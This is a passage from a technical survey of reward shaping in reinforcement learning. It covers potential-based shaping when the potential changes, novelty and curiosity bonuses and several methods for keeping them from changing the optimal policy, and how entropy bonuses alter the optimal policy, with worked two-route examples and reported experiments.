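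The guarantee fails if the program looks up the current values of both potentials at every step. Suppose that, in the two-route task, Φ(W) is 1 when the agent enters W and an update lowers it to 0 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 1 on entering and loses nothing on leaving, so the wide route totals 1.5, more than the narrow one. An agent could exploit any potential that tends to fall in the states it has just visited.

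Replay causes a related problem. Many learners store past transitions in a buffer and train on them repeatedly in random order. Suppose the buffer contains two trips along the wide route, one recorded when Φ(W) was 2 and the other after an update had corrected it to 0. On the second trip, the agent tried a different action in W.

| Trip | Reward for entering W | Reward for leaving W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
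| Early, Φ(W) = 2 | 2 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Late, Φ(W) = 0 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each trip has the right total, but Q-learning does not use trip totals. It adds the average reward for entering W, which is 1, to the value of the best action found there, which is 0.5. The resulting estimate for the wide route is 1.5, so Q-learning ranks that route higher until the early trip drops out of the buffer.

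Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the buffer. If the program recomputes only the arrival terms and keeps the old departure terms, the potentials no longer cancel. If it recomputes both terms of every stored transition with the same current potential, the buffer contains ordinary potential-based shaping, and the theorem for fixed potentials applies until the next update.

Recent papers disagree on whether the guarantee holds while the potential is still being trained. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* trains its potential alongside the agent, using a model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. It cites Devlin and Kudenko for the claim that policy invariance still holds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential that estimates how much text a language model has left to write.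 They warn that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes along with the policy, and advise freezing it.

Learning the potential does not in itself change which policies are optimal. If the program pairs the potentials correctly, every run's return falls by Φ(s₀,t₀), wherever the potentials came from, even if that was the agent's own value estimates. Learning the potential does change the learner's target, because the correct Q-values are now Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t) and move whenever the potential does. A learner that updates one action at a time will have some estimates based on an old potential and some on a new one, and may rank the actions wrongly until the old estimates are updated. Devlin and Kudenko expect this to be temporary for a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence.

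After each update, the image-based method recomputes the shaping rewards in its buffer with the newest potential, instead of using Devlin and Kudenko's pairing for this data. The learner therefore faces a series of tasks with the same optimal policies but different Q-values. Freezing the potential, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, gives the learner a fixed target but is not necessary to preserve the optimal policies.

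A potential can also change because the agent's instructions change. In the system of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model splits the task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one, and the score serves as the potential. They claim that bad scores "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point". But their formula uses the old subgoal to score both the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches, even on the step where the agent moves on to a new subgoal. Suppose the agent finishes a subgoal with a score of 1 and starts the next with a score of 0. The formula adds the 1, discounted by γ, when the agent reaches the state, but subtracts 0 when it leaves. Each completed subgoal then gives a lasting bonus, so the guarantee does not hold for the formula as written. Using the new subgoal to score the state the agent reaches would fix this.

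### Potentials that depend on the action

Often a designer knows which action is good in a state, not how good the state is. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. Their "look-ahead advice" adds

F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a),

where a' is the next action. The sum still cancels, but it now leaves Φ(s,a), which differs between the actions in a state. The shaped Q-values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a), and the action with the highest shaped value need not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain.

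In the two-route task, a designer might recommend the narrow route by giving it a potential of 1 in S. Its shaped value is then 1 − 1 = 0, while the wide route keeps its value of 0.5. An agent that compares the shaped values therefore takes the wide route, despite the designer's recommendation. If it adds the potentials back before comparing, the values are again 1 and 0.5, and it takes the narrow route.

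Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, wanted to spare designers this trouble. An expert would write any reward R† at all, such as 1 for every move to the right, and the method would turn it into a potential. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second value function Φ for the reward −R†, and uses the current estimates of Φ as a changing, action-dependent potential. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies

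Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')],

and rearranging this shows that the average shaping reward, γE[Φ(s',a')] − Φ(s,a), is exactly R†(s,a). Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived that the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by Φ₀(s,a), the potential at the beginning of training. If Φ starts at zero, there would be nothing to add back.

These two results are hard to reconcile. An agent that receives R† on average at every step is learning a task with reward R + R†, which can easily have a different optimum.

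Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the second derivation. The shaping rewards that follow a decision at time t add up to −Φ_t(s,a), where Φ_t is the potential at that time. Φ₀ is correct only for the first decision of training. Suppose R† gives 1 for choosing the wide route. Φ for that choice falls from 0 towards −1, so its shaped value rises to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is higher than the narrow route's 1. The agent would have to add the current potential, −1, to get back to 0.5.

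The original experiments could not have revealed this, because their advice was good. One experiment rewarded moves to the right and down in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent learned faster than one without advice, and Behboudian and colleagues reproduced that result. They then tested bad advice in a 2-by-2 grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and an "expert" gave the agent 1 for certain moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help. An agent that added the current potential back found the optimal policy.

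The correction also removed the benefit of good advice. When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the shaping reward and the correction. Suppose the agent learned the value of a recommended action when the action's potential was −0.2, so the agent's estimate is 0.2 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −0.5, the correction subtracts 0.5, and the good action now looks 0.3 worse than it is. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence the choice of actions directly, with a weight that fades to zero during training.

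### Limited training and limited learners

Even when all these conditions hold, a misleading potential can leave the agent with a suboptimal policy if training stops too early. If training had ended before the agent with Φ(W) = 1 tried the narrow route, its true return would have been 0.5 instead of 1.

A change to the potentials can affect learning even if it carries no information. Müller and Kudenko studied the effect of adding the same constant c to every potential except the terminal ones. This changes the shaping reward by −c on the last step and by −(1 − γ)c on every other step. The discounted total changes by −c for every run, so the optimal policy and the ranking of policies stay the same. But the constant affects whether a step looks better or worse than the agent's starting estimates, and so whether the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko derive shifts that make shaping more effective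 without changing those estimates, which are awkward to set in a neural network.

The image-based method applies this advice. Its tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and it scales the potential to lie between 0 and 0.9. On the final step, shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent is leaving, so the shaped reward is at least 0.1. If the state next to the goal had a potential of 2, the shaped reward for the final step would be −1, and an agent whose estimates start at 0 would at first learn to avoid the goal.

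For some learners, a potential that meets every condition has no effect. The R-max algorithm builds a model of the task and assumes that anything it has rarely tried leads to the best possible outcome. When it plans, its simulated runs stop at these unknown states. Grześ shows that if the unknown states have potentials of 0, the shaping rewards cancel within the plan, and even a very informative potential does not change where the agent explores. To guide exploration, the designer has to give unknown states potentials above 0. These potentials preserve the algorithm's optimism, and once a state is known, its potential cancels like any other.

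More training does not always correct a bad potential either. Suppose a learner cannot tell N from W, and values each move by its immediate reward plus an estimate of what follows. Without shaping, it values the two routes equally. With Φ(W) = 1, the wide route gives 1 immediately and the narrow route 0. The agent loses that 1 on leaving W, but the loss lowers the learner's single estimate for both states, so the wide route still looks better by 1 however long training lasts. A learner that added up the actual rewards to the end of each run would get 1 for the narrow route and 0.5 for the wide one, and would choose the narrow route.

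## Novelty bonuses and attempts to make them safe for the optimum

To write a useful potential, a designer needs some idea of which states are good. Without one, the designer can reward the agent for reaching anything new. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation because the bonus comes from the agent's own experience and not from the task. The simplest version counts visits and gives the agent a bonus of α/n on its n-th visit to a state, where α sets the size of the bonus. Counting fails when almost every camera image or game screen is different, so other versions measure surprise. The agent trains a network to predict what will follow each action and receives the network's error as a bonus. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which trains a network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error,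 which again serves as the bonus, tends to be large on screens unlike those seen before.

These bonuses can let an agent learn a task it otherwise would not. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent did not find the goal in any trial without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Agents trained on 48 Atari games with the bonus as their only reward outscored a random player in about three quarters of the games.

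### How a novelty bonus changes the optimum

The potential-based theorem does not cover such a bonus, which depends on the agent's past actions and is never negative, so later bonuses cannot cancel earlier ones. Defining a potential over the agent's whole history, equal to the bonus collected so far, does not solve this. Without discounting, each new bonus is then a difference of potentials, but the potential at the end of the episode depends on the agent's actions. Like other non-zero terminal potentials, it can therefore change the optimal policy.

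Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that a visit-count bonus can teach an agent to delay reaching its goal. Suppose the bonus for the nth visit to a square is α/n, the counts restart in every episode, α is 0.025 and γ is 0.995. An agent is one step from a goal worth 1, on a square it has just entered for the first time. Each step of waiting reduces the discounted goal reward by about 0.005. The first wait counts as a second visit and gives a bonus of 0.0125, and the next two give 0.0083 and 0.0063. A fourth would give 0.005, which only offsets the loss, so the best policy under the combined reward is to wait three times.

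If the counts covered all of training, the bonus and the problem would both shrink. Prediction errors also shrink as the network learns, except where the outcome is random. As Burda and colleagues explain, even a perfect model of a random transition has an expected error equal to the transition's entropy, so the agent can keep collecting that bonus forever. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step has a discounted return of 2, twice the value of a goal worth 1.

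To test this, they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* cites this result as an agent becoming "addicted" to the screen, which overstates the slower learning that the experiment measured. Whether the optimum also changed depends on how large the bonus was compared with the goal reward.

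RND avoids part of the problem because its network does not have to predict what comes next, but a screen that never repeats is always new. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a maze could look at a fresh image of white noise at any time, and RND gave its highest bonuses for doing so. Danger can attract an agent in a similar way. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes an agent that jumped back and forth over a moving skull in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

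The two-route task shows the fault if W contains an unpredictable screen, so that entering W always gives a bonus of 0.6. The wide route then totals 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the narrow route still totals 1.

### Fading the bonus out

The most direct repair is to remove the bonus before training ends. Behboudian and colleagues do this in their method with fading advice, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent keeps two sets of estimates. Q(s,a) estimates the return from the task reward alone, and Φ(s,a) estimates the return from −R†, the negative of the advice. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

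Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0.

The method preserves the optimal policy because the reward from which the agent learns Q never changes, and once ξ is 0 the agent behaves like one that never had any advice, provided that enough training and exploration remain after that point. Suppose the advice in the two-route task gives 1 for going wide, and the agent has already learned both sets of estimates. It compares 1 for the narrow route with 0.5 + ξ for the wide one. With C = 5, ξ falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, so the agent switches to the narrow route in the fourth episode.

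In the 2-by-2 grid where the 2015 method had failed, PIES reached the optimal policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without any, slightly in that grid and more clearly in the 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, the experimenters chose C to suit the advice, using C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice in the small grid. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way. The experimenters also did not test bad advice in the larger tasks.

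### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the method of *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, keeps the bonus throughout training but makes the agent pay it back. If an episode has N steps and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the agent receives each one as usual until the last step, where the shaping reward is

−[F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ].

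The divisions by γ compensate for discounting. An amount subtracted k steps after the bonus counts for only γᵏ as much, so it must be 1/γᵏ times the bonus to cancel it. With the screen in W and no discounting, the agent gains 0.6 on entering W and loses 0.6 on the last step, which leaves the wide route at 0.5.

This preserves the optimal policies because any bonus the agent receives from time t onward is cancelled when it is subtracted at the end of the episode. Only the subtraction of bonuses from before t remains. That subtraction is scaled up to offset discounting, so its discounted value is the same whenever the episode ends, and the agent cannot reduce it by stalling. It is therefore the same for every action at time t, as Φ(s) was in ordinary potential-based shaping.

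The proof assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. Visit counts and prediction errors meet this condition, but a bonus for "empowerment" (how much the agent's future actions can influence what happens) generally does not. The method also requires episodes that end, since otherwise the bonuses would never be offset.

The paper presents the delay as an advantage. An agent that discovered at once that the bonus adds nothing overall would stop following it, so cancelling the bonus only at the end gives it time to guide exploration. But the delay also causes false associations, because the last step carries a large penalty and in many tasks is the step that reaches the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the running average of the bonus from each bonus, so that the amount left to cancel at the end is zero on average.

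### Repaying the bonus sooner

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced later in 2024, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. The new shaping reward at time t is

F′_t = F_t − Σ m(t,i) F_i / γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over all steps i up to t,

where m(t,i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent cannot repay a bonus before receiving it. The proof is the same as for PBIM and needs the same assumption about later actions. It also works in reverse: any potential-based term that meets the method's condition for preserving the optimum is equal to some bonus with a repayment schedule.

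In the experiments, a penalty cancelled each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever came first. A delay of 0 removes the bonus, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. With D = 1, the shaping reward on most steps is F_t − F_{t−1}/γ. This is potential-based shaping with the last bonus divided by γ as the potential, so the agent gains when novelty rises and loses when it falls.

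Forbes and colleagues compared these schedules in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 within 640 steps. The agent learned with PPO and received a visit-count bonus that restarted in every episode. The bonus seldom changes the best action in the "weak" setting (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) but often does in the "strong" setting (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995). The table gives how many million training steps the agent took to learn the task and the average length of its episodes afterwards.

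| Bonus | Weak: training steps | Weak: episode length | Strong: training steps | Strong: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | – |
| Unchanged | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
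| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 8.71 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

In the strong setting, the agent with the unchanged bonus delayed finishing, as the calculation predicts, and took 62 steps where others needed about 36. Normalised PBIM learned quickly, but its episodes still took 51 steps after 10 million training steps, even though its optimal policy is the same as the task's. Subtracting the bonus 10 steps after it was given led to fast learning and short episodes. At γ = 0.995, the amount subtracted is only about 5% larger than the bonus, and the delay is still long enough for the bonus to have an effect.

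These figures seem to come from one training run per entry, with the variation measured across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences in speed may be due to chance. The best delay also depends on the task. In a second test, a Q-learning agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. It could learn this in about 500 episodes without a bonus, but with a large RND bonus it took around 4,000 and ended up with a longer path. With repayment after one step, all ten agents found the shortest path, with or without normalisation. With D = 10 and no normalisation, the agents did not consistently find it.

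### Limiting the bonus where it would change a decision

Repayment makes the total bonus the same whatever the agent does, which is more than is needed to preserve the optimum. For example, the bonus of 0.4 for entering W was harmless without repayment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ADOPS, that changes only the bonuses that would alter a decision.

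The ideal version uses separate values for the task reward, marked E, and for the bonus, marked I. For each action it calculates a limit

L = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s').

At this limit, the action's combined value equals that of the best policy for the task. If the action is suboptimal for the task, the method caps its bonus at L − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. If the action is optimal, the method raises any bonus below L to L. When several optimal policies give different values of V_I(s), the method uses the highest.

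For the wide route with the screen in W, L = 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5. The method cuts the bonus from 0.6 to just under 0.5, which brings the wide route's total to just under 1. This bonus is never subtracted later, so the method does not require episodes to end. It also does not require the bonus to be independent of later actions.

ADOPS is consistent with the 1999 theorem that only potential-based terms are safe in every task, because it fits the bonus to the task at hand. The ideal version needs the optimal Q-values, so the practical version replaces them with a critic's estimates for the agent's current policy. If those estimates are exact, the same actions have negative advantages under the combined reward as under the task reward, so the bonus cannot make a change for the worse look like an improvement.

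It can, however, hide an improvement. Suppose the agent currently always goes wide, so V_E(S) = 0.5 and V_I(S) = 0.6. For the narrow route, L = 0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.1, so the method adds a bonus of 0.1. Both routes then total 1.1, and the agent has no reason to switch. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the learner never settles on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is at least as good when bonuses are computed from the old policy's values, and strictly better when they are computed from the new one's. Always going wide is unstable because the cap on the wide route takes effect once the agent switches to the narrow one.

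The guarantee is also weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which leaves all advantages unchanged. With the ideal version, the wide route is worse by only ε under the combined reward, and Forbes and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments. A learner with noisy estimates could not detect that difference, but choosing the wrong route would lower its true return by 0.5.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

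The hardest reported test of all four methods used Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must find keys and cross hazardous rooms. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a player making random moves finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Forbes and colleagues trained agents with PPO and an RND bonus, and compared each repair with the unmodified bonus. They ran each method 20 times, except GRM (10 runs per version) and PBIM (one run per version).

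Both PBIM agents scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the bonus had a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus from the first step could grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ before it was subtracted. Discounting cancels this growth when viewed from the start of the episode, but an agent near the end faces the full penalty whatever it does next, and any effect of its current action is negligible by comparison. Penalties of this size almost immediately pushed the probability of standing still to 1. Normalisation did not help, since even a small deviation from the average bonus becomes enormous. In the key-and-door grid, with γ = 0.99, the bonus grew by a factor of at most about 615.

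GRM worked better with shorter delays, and best with D = 1. Even so, it scored significantly below the unmodified bonus, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). PIES here reduced the weight on the bonus in the reward instead of learning the advice separately. It did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

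All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the unmodified bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). ADOPES starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction, because the critic's estimates are poor early in training. With three versions tested against the same baseline, this is modest evidence of an improvement. The evidence that ADOPS beats PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions.

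### Fading out or converting

Fading works with any kind of bonus and needs no theory about it, but the designer has to decide when the agent can do without the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing it halfway through training was apparently too early. Forbes and colleagues suspected that the usual weight on the bonus was too high, so the early success of PIES may have come from reducing that weight rather than from removing the bonus altogether. A version of ADOPES that started at half the usual weight did learn faster. Designers face a similar timing problem when they lower the weight on an entropy bonus.

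Converting the bonus preserves the optimal policy from the start, so there is no such date to choose. The drawback is that the agent may learn that the bonus has no overall value before it has learned the task. Forbes and colleagues give this as the reason normalised PBIM was slower than the unchanged bonus in the weak setting.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give another reason not to take back the novelty bonus at the end of an episode, which is that the agent's discoveries are still useful in the next one. They propose a potential φ that depends on the whole history of training, never falls and has an upper limit, such as the number of different levers the agent has tried. The shaping reward is γφ(new history) − φ(old history), and φ carries over between episodes. Because φ is bounded, its total further rise eventually drops below any chosen amount, and from then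 on a policy can gain at most that amount by seeking novelty. With discounting, this argument also requires episodes of equal length, because otherwise the final potential is worth more to an agent that finishes sooner.

They tested the idea with PPO on a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the flag. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimum but did not help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gather speed. When φ was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car lost almost no reward by rolling back, and it learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping. The same approach could keep an agent from fixating on a television that shows random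 images. The designer would reward each new record in the prediction model's accuracy on a fixed set of transitions, rather than the current prediction error. An agent cannot keep improving that accuracy by watching random images.

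## How an entropy bonus changes the objective

An entropy bonus, unlike a novelty bonus, is available in familiar states as well as new ones. According to *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), Williams and Peng added an entropy term to a reinforcement learning algorithm in 1991 to promote exploration. Methods as recent as *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) still train agents on return plus entropy. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

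J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t + τH(π(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over all steps t.

The temperature τ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for more randomness. The objective matches the original task only when τ = 0, and any other temperature usually changes the optimal policy.

### The soft Bellman equation

Take a single decision first, with known values Q(a). A policy π then earns Σ π(a)Q(a) + τH(π). The best policy turns out to be the softmax of the values,

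π_B(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/τ).

A short calculation proves it, which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, carry out for the more general case of a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives Q(a) = τ ln π_B(a) + τ ln Z. Putting this in place of Q(a) in the agent's earnings gives

Σ π(a)Q(a) + τH(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_B).

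The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π = π_B and lowers the total otherwise. So the softmax policy π_B maximizes the objective, and the maximum is τ ln Z, the log-sum-exp of the values.

For two actions with values of 10 and 8 at τ = 1, the softmax policy takes the better action 88% of the time. Its expected value is 9.76 and its entropy is 0.37, and their sum, 10.13, is the log-sum-exp of the two values. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the highest value and exceeds it by at most τ ln|A|, the entropy bonus for choosing uniformly among all the actions.

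In a task with many steps, the agent faces this problem in every state, and the values now include the entropy bonuses it will collect later. The log-sum-exp therefore takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

Q_τ(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γV_τ(s') ], with V_τ(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q_τ(s,a)/τ).

This is the soft Bellman equation. Q_τ(s,a) leaves out the bonus for the current state, because that bonus is the same whichever action the agent happens to draw. The soft-optimal policy is

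π_τ(a|s) = exp( (Q_τ(s,a) − V_τ(s)) / τ ).

Geist and colleagues prove that when γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution and there is exactly one soft-optimal policy. An ordinary task may have many optimal policies, but an entropy bonus requires the agent to spread its choices among equally good actions in one particular way.

Entropy is the average of −ln π(a|s), so one can think of the agent as receiving a bonus of −τ ln π(a|s) for each action it takes, which is larger for rarer actions. Rearranging the policy formula gives Q_τ(s,a) − τ ln π_τ(a|s) = V_τ(s) for every action. At the soft optimum, then, a worse action is just rare enough for its larger bonus to make up for its lower Q_τ.

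### Why the bonus does not cancel

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because every policy collects the same total shaping reward from a given start. The total entropy bonus, however, depends on the policy. In the two-route task, an agent that always takes the narrow route makes no random choices and collects no bonus. An agent that always takes the wide route and then picks one of the four actions in W uniformly at random collects τ ln 4, or about 1.39τ. Entropy is never negative when the set of actions is finite, so later bonuses can't cancel this one.

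The bonus also depends on the policy, so it is not a fixed function of the transition. Geist and colleagues express the regularised value of a policy as its ordinary value under a reward that depends on that policy. For a fixed policy, −τ ln π(a|s) is an ordinary reward, but the optimisation compares many policies, and the reward changes with each one.

### Payment for having options later

At τ = 1, state W is worth 0.5 + ln 4 = 1.89 in the two-route task, while N, with its single action, is worth exactly 1. The agent is still in S when it compares these numbers, and the softmax formula gives the narrow route a probability of

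p = exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + 4 exp(0.5/τ)) = 1 / (1 + 4 exp(−0.5/τ)).

At τ = 1, the agent takes the narrow route with probability 0.29. It usually takes the other route, which has half the reward, because that route also earns an entropy bonus for the four options that follow. The two routes are equally likely at τ = 0.5/ln 4, or about 0.36, and at τ = 0.1 the agent takes the narrow route with probability 0.974.

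When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the soft-optimal policy follows each complete path with a probability proportional to exp(return/τ), so the formula amounts to a weighted count of paths. The two-route task has five paths, one with a return of 1 and four with a return of 0.5. As the temperature rises, the returns matter less, and p falls towards 1/5. The rule does not hold when transitions are random, because the agent chooses its actions but not their results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against including the randomness of the transitions in the bonus, because this would draw the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

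When such an agent is used as a sampler, it favors outcomes that can be reached by more paths. Suppose an agent picks two beads, each red or blue, and only the final pair matters. One order of picks gives two reds, one gives two blues, and two give a mixed pair. If all three results have the same reward, the soft-optimal policy makes the mixed pair half the time. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) reports that Bengio and colleagues noted this bias in 2021, finding that the agent reaches an outcome with a probability proportional to its intended weight times the number of paths to it.

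*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) studies a correction to the reward that removes the bias. For each state, the designer chooses a probability distribution over the states that can come just before it. The correction adds τ times the logarithm of the previous state's probability to the reward of each step. With equal probabilities, this lowers the reward for a step into the mixed pair by τ ln 2, because the agent could have come from one red bead or from one blue one. The weight of each mixed path is halved, so each of the three results has probability one third. If there is only one path to every state, the correction is zero.

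Economists have a model in which options really are worth this much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes an agent that sees a random extra payoff for every action at every step, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, and takes the action with the highest total. To an observer who cannot see the extra payoffs, the agent's choices follow the softmax formula exactly. If the extra payoffs average zero, being in W is worth 0.5 + τ ln 4, because the agent can take the action with the largest of four draws. An agent trained with an entropy bonus behaves as though these payoffs existed, but the actual task does not include them, so the agent's true return is lower.

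When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the width of the range of acceptable actions replaces the number of options. A uniform choice from a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative if w is below 1. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent twice chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

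The correct first choice is a negative number, which leads to the good state. But at τ = 1, ignoring the slight discount, the good state has a soft value of about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent has to act precisely there. The bad state has a higher soft value, −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, because the agent can do anything there. In the experiment, soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that maximises return plus entropy, settled on the middle of the positive half of the range, while PPO correctly chose the negative half.

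Zhang, Chang and Gao also prove that this can happen at any state of any task with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. In the extra state, one range of actions continues to the original next state and another range ends the episode. By choosing the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending the episode, they can give the extra state any soft value. This lets them choose the soft-optimal policy without changing the optimal policy for the task reward. If they do this at every state, the soft-optimal policy can be as bad as the worst policy of the original task. More training or better exploration would not help, because that policy is optimal for the objective with the entropy bonus.

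### A bonus for the current state only

Many algorithms described as using an entropy bonus do not maximise J(π). A policy-gradient method takes small steps that raise the probabilities of actions with a positive advantage and lower the others. The simplest way to add entropy is to push the probabilities in the current state slightly towards uniform at each update, while still calculating the advantages from task rewards alone. The agent is then not rewarded for reaching states where it can act randomly later.

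Schulman and colleagues call this one-step version "naive" and the full version "proper". They compare the penalty for departing from the reference policy to "mental effort". In this comparison, the one-step version counts the effort of the present decision but ignores the later effort it will require. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the one-step term an "entropy cost" and the term that enters future values an "entropy reward".

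The difference is large in the two-route task. If the advantages leave out later bonuses, W is worth only 0.5, and training settles on a policy that takes the narrow route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/τ)).

| Temperature | Full bonus: probability of narrow | Full bonus: true return | One-step: probability of narrow | One-step: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
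| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

With the one-step version, the agent is always more likely to take the narrow route in this example. This may not hold in other tasks, because the agent's later choices are still random, which lowers the value of a route that needs precision. Suppose N had four actions, one with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 0. At τ = 1 the agent would choose the good action only 48% of the time, so the narrow route would be worth 0.48 to it, slightly less than the wide route's 0.5. An agent that always chose the good action would get 1.

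Schulman and colleagues tried both versions on Atari games with τ = 0.01, using settings tuned for the one-step version. The full version performed as well as the one-step version, or possibly better. At such a low temperature the two versions have similar optima unless the differences in task reward are also tiny, so the result is weak evidence about higher temperatures.

### Longer episodes

The bonus also affects how soon an agent finishes. In a task with one state and two actions, "finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "wait" gives 0 and leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy finishes immediately and has a true return of 1.

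At τ = 1, the soft Bellman equation for this state is V = ln( exp(1) + exp(0.9V) ), which gives V = 2.51. The probability of finishing is therefore exp(1 − 2.51), or about 0.22. The agent usually waits, even though waiting gains it nothing in the task, because each further decision adds an entropy bonus and the bonuses stop when the episode ends.

If a KL penalty towards the uniform policy replaces the entropy bonus at the same temperature, the penalty in each step is τ(ln 2 − H). The agent therefore receives the same entropy term as before, minus a constant 0.69 per step. The equation becomes V = ln( ½exp(1) + ½exp(0.9V) ), whose solution is V = 0.92.

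| Term added to the task reward | Probability of finishing at each step | Average number of steps | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.92 |

If an agent finishes with probability p at each step, its return G satisfies G = p + 0.9(1 − p)G. Solving for G gives the returns above, G = p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

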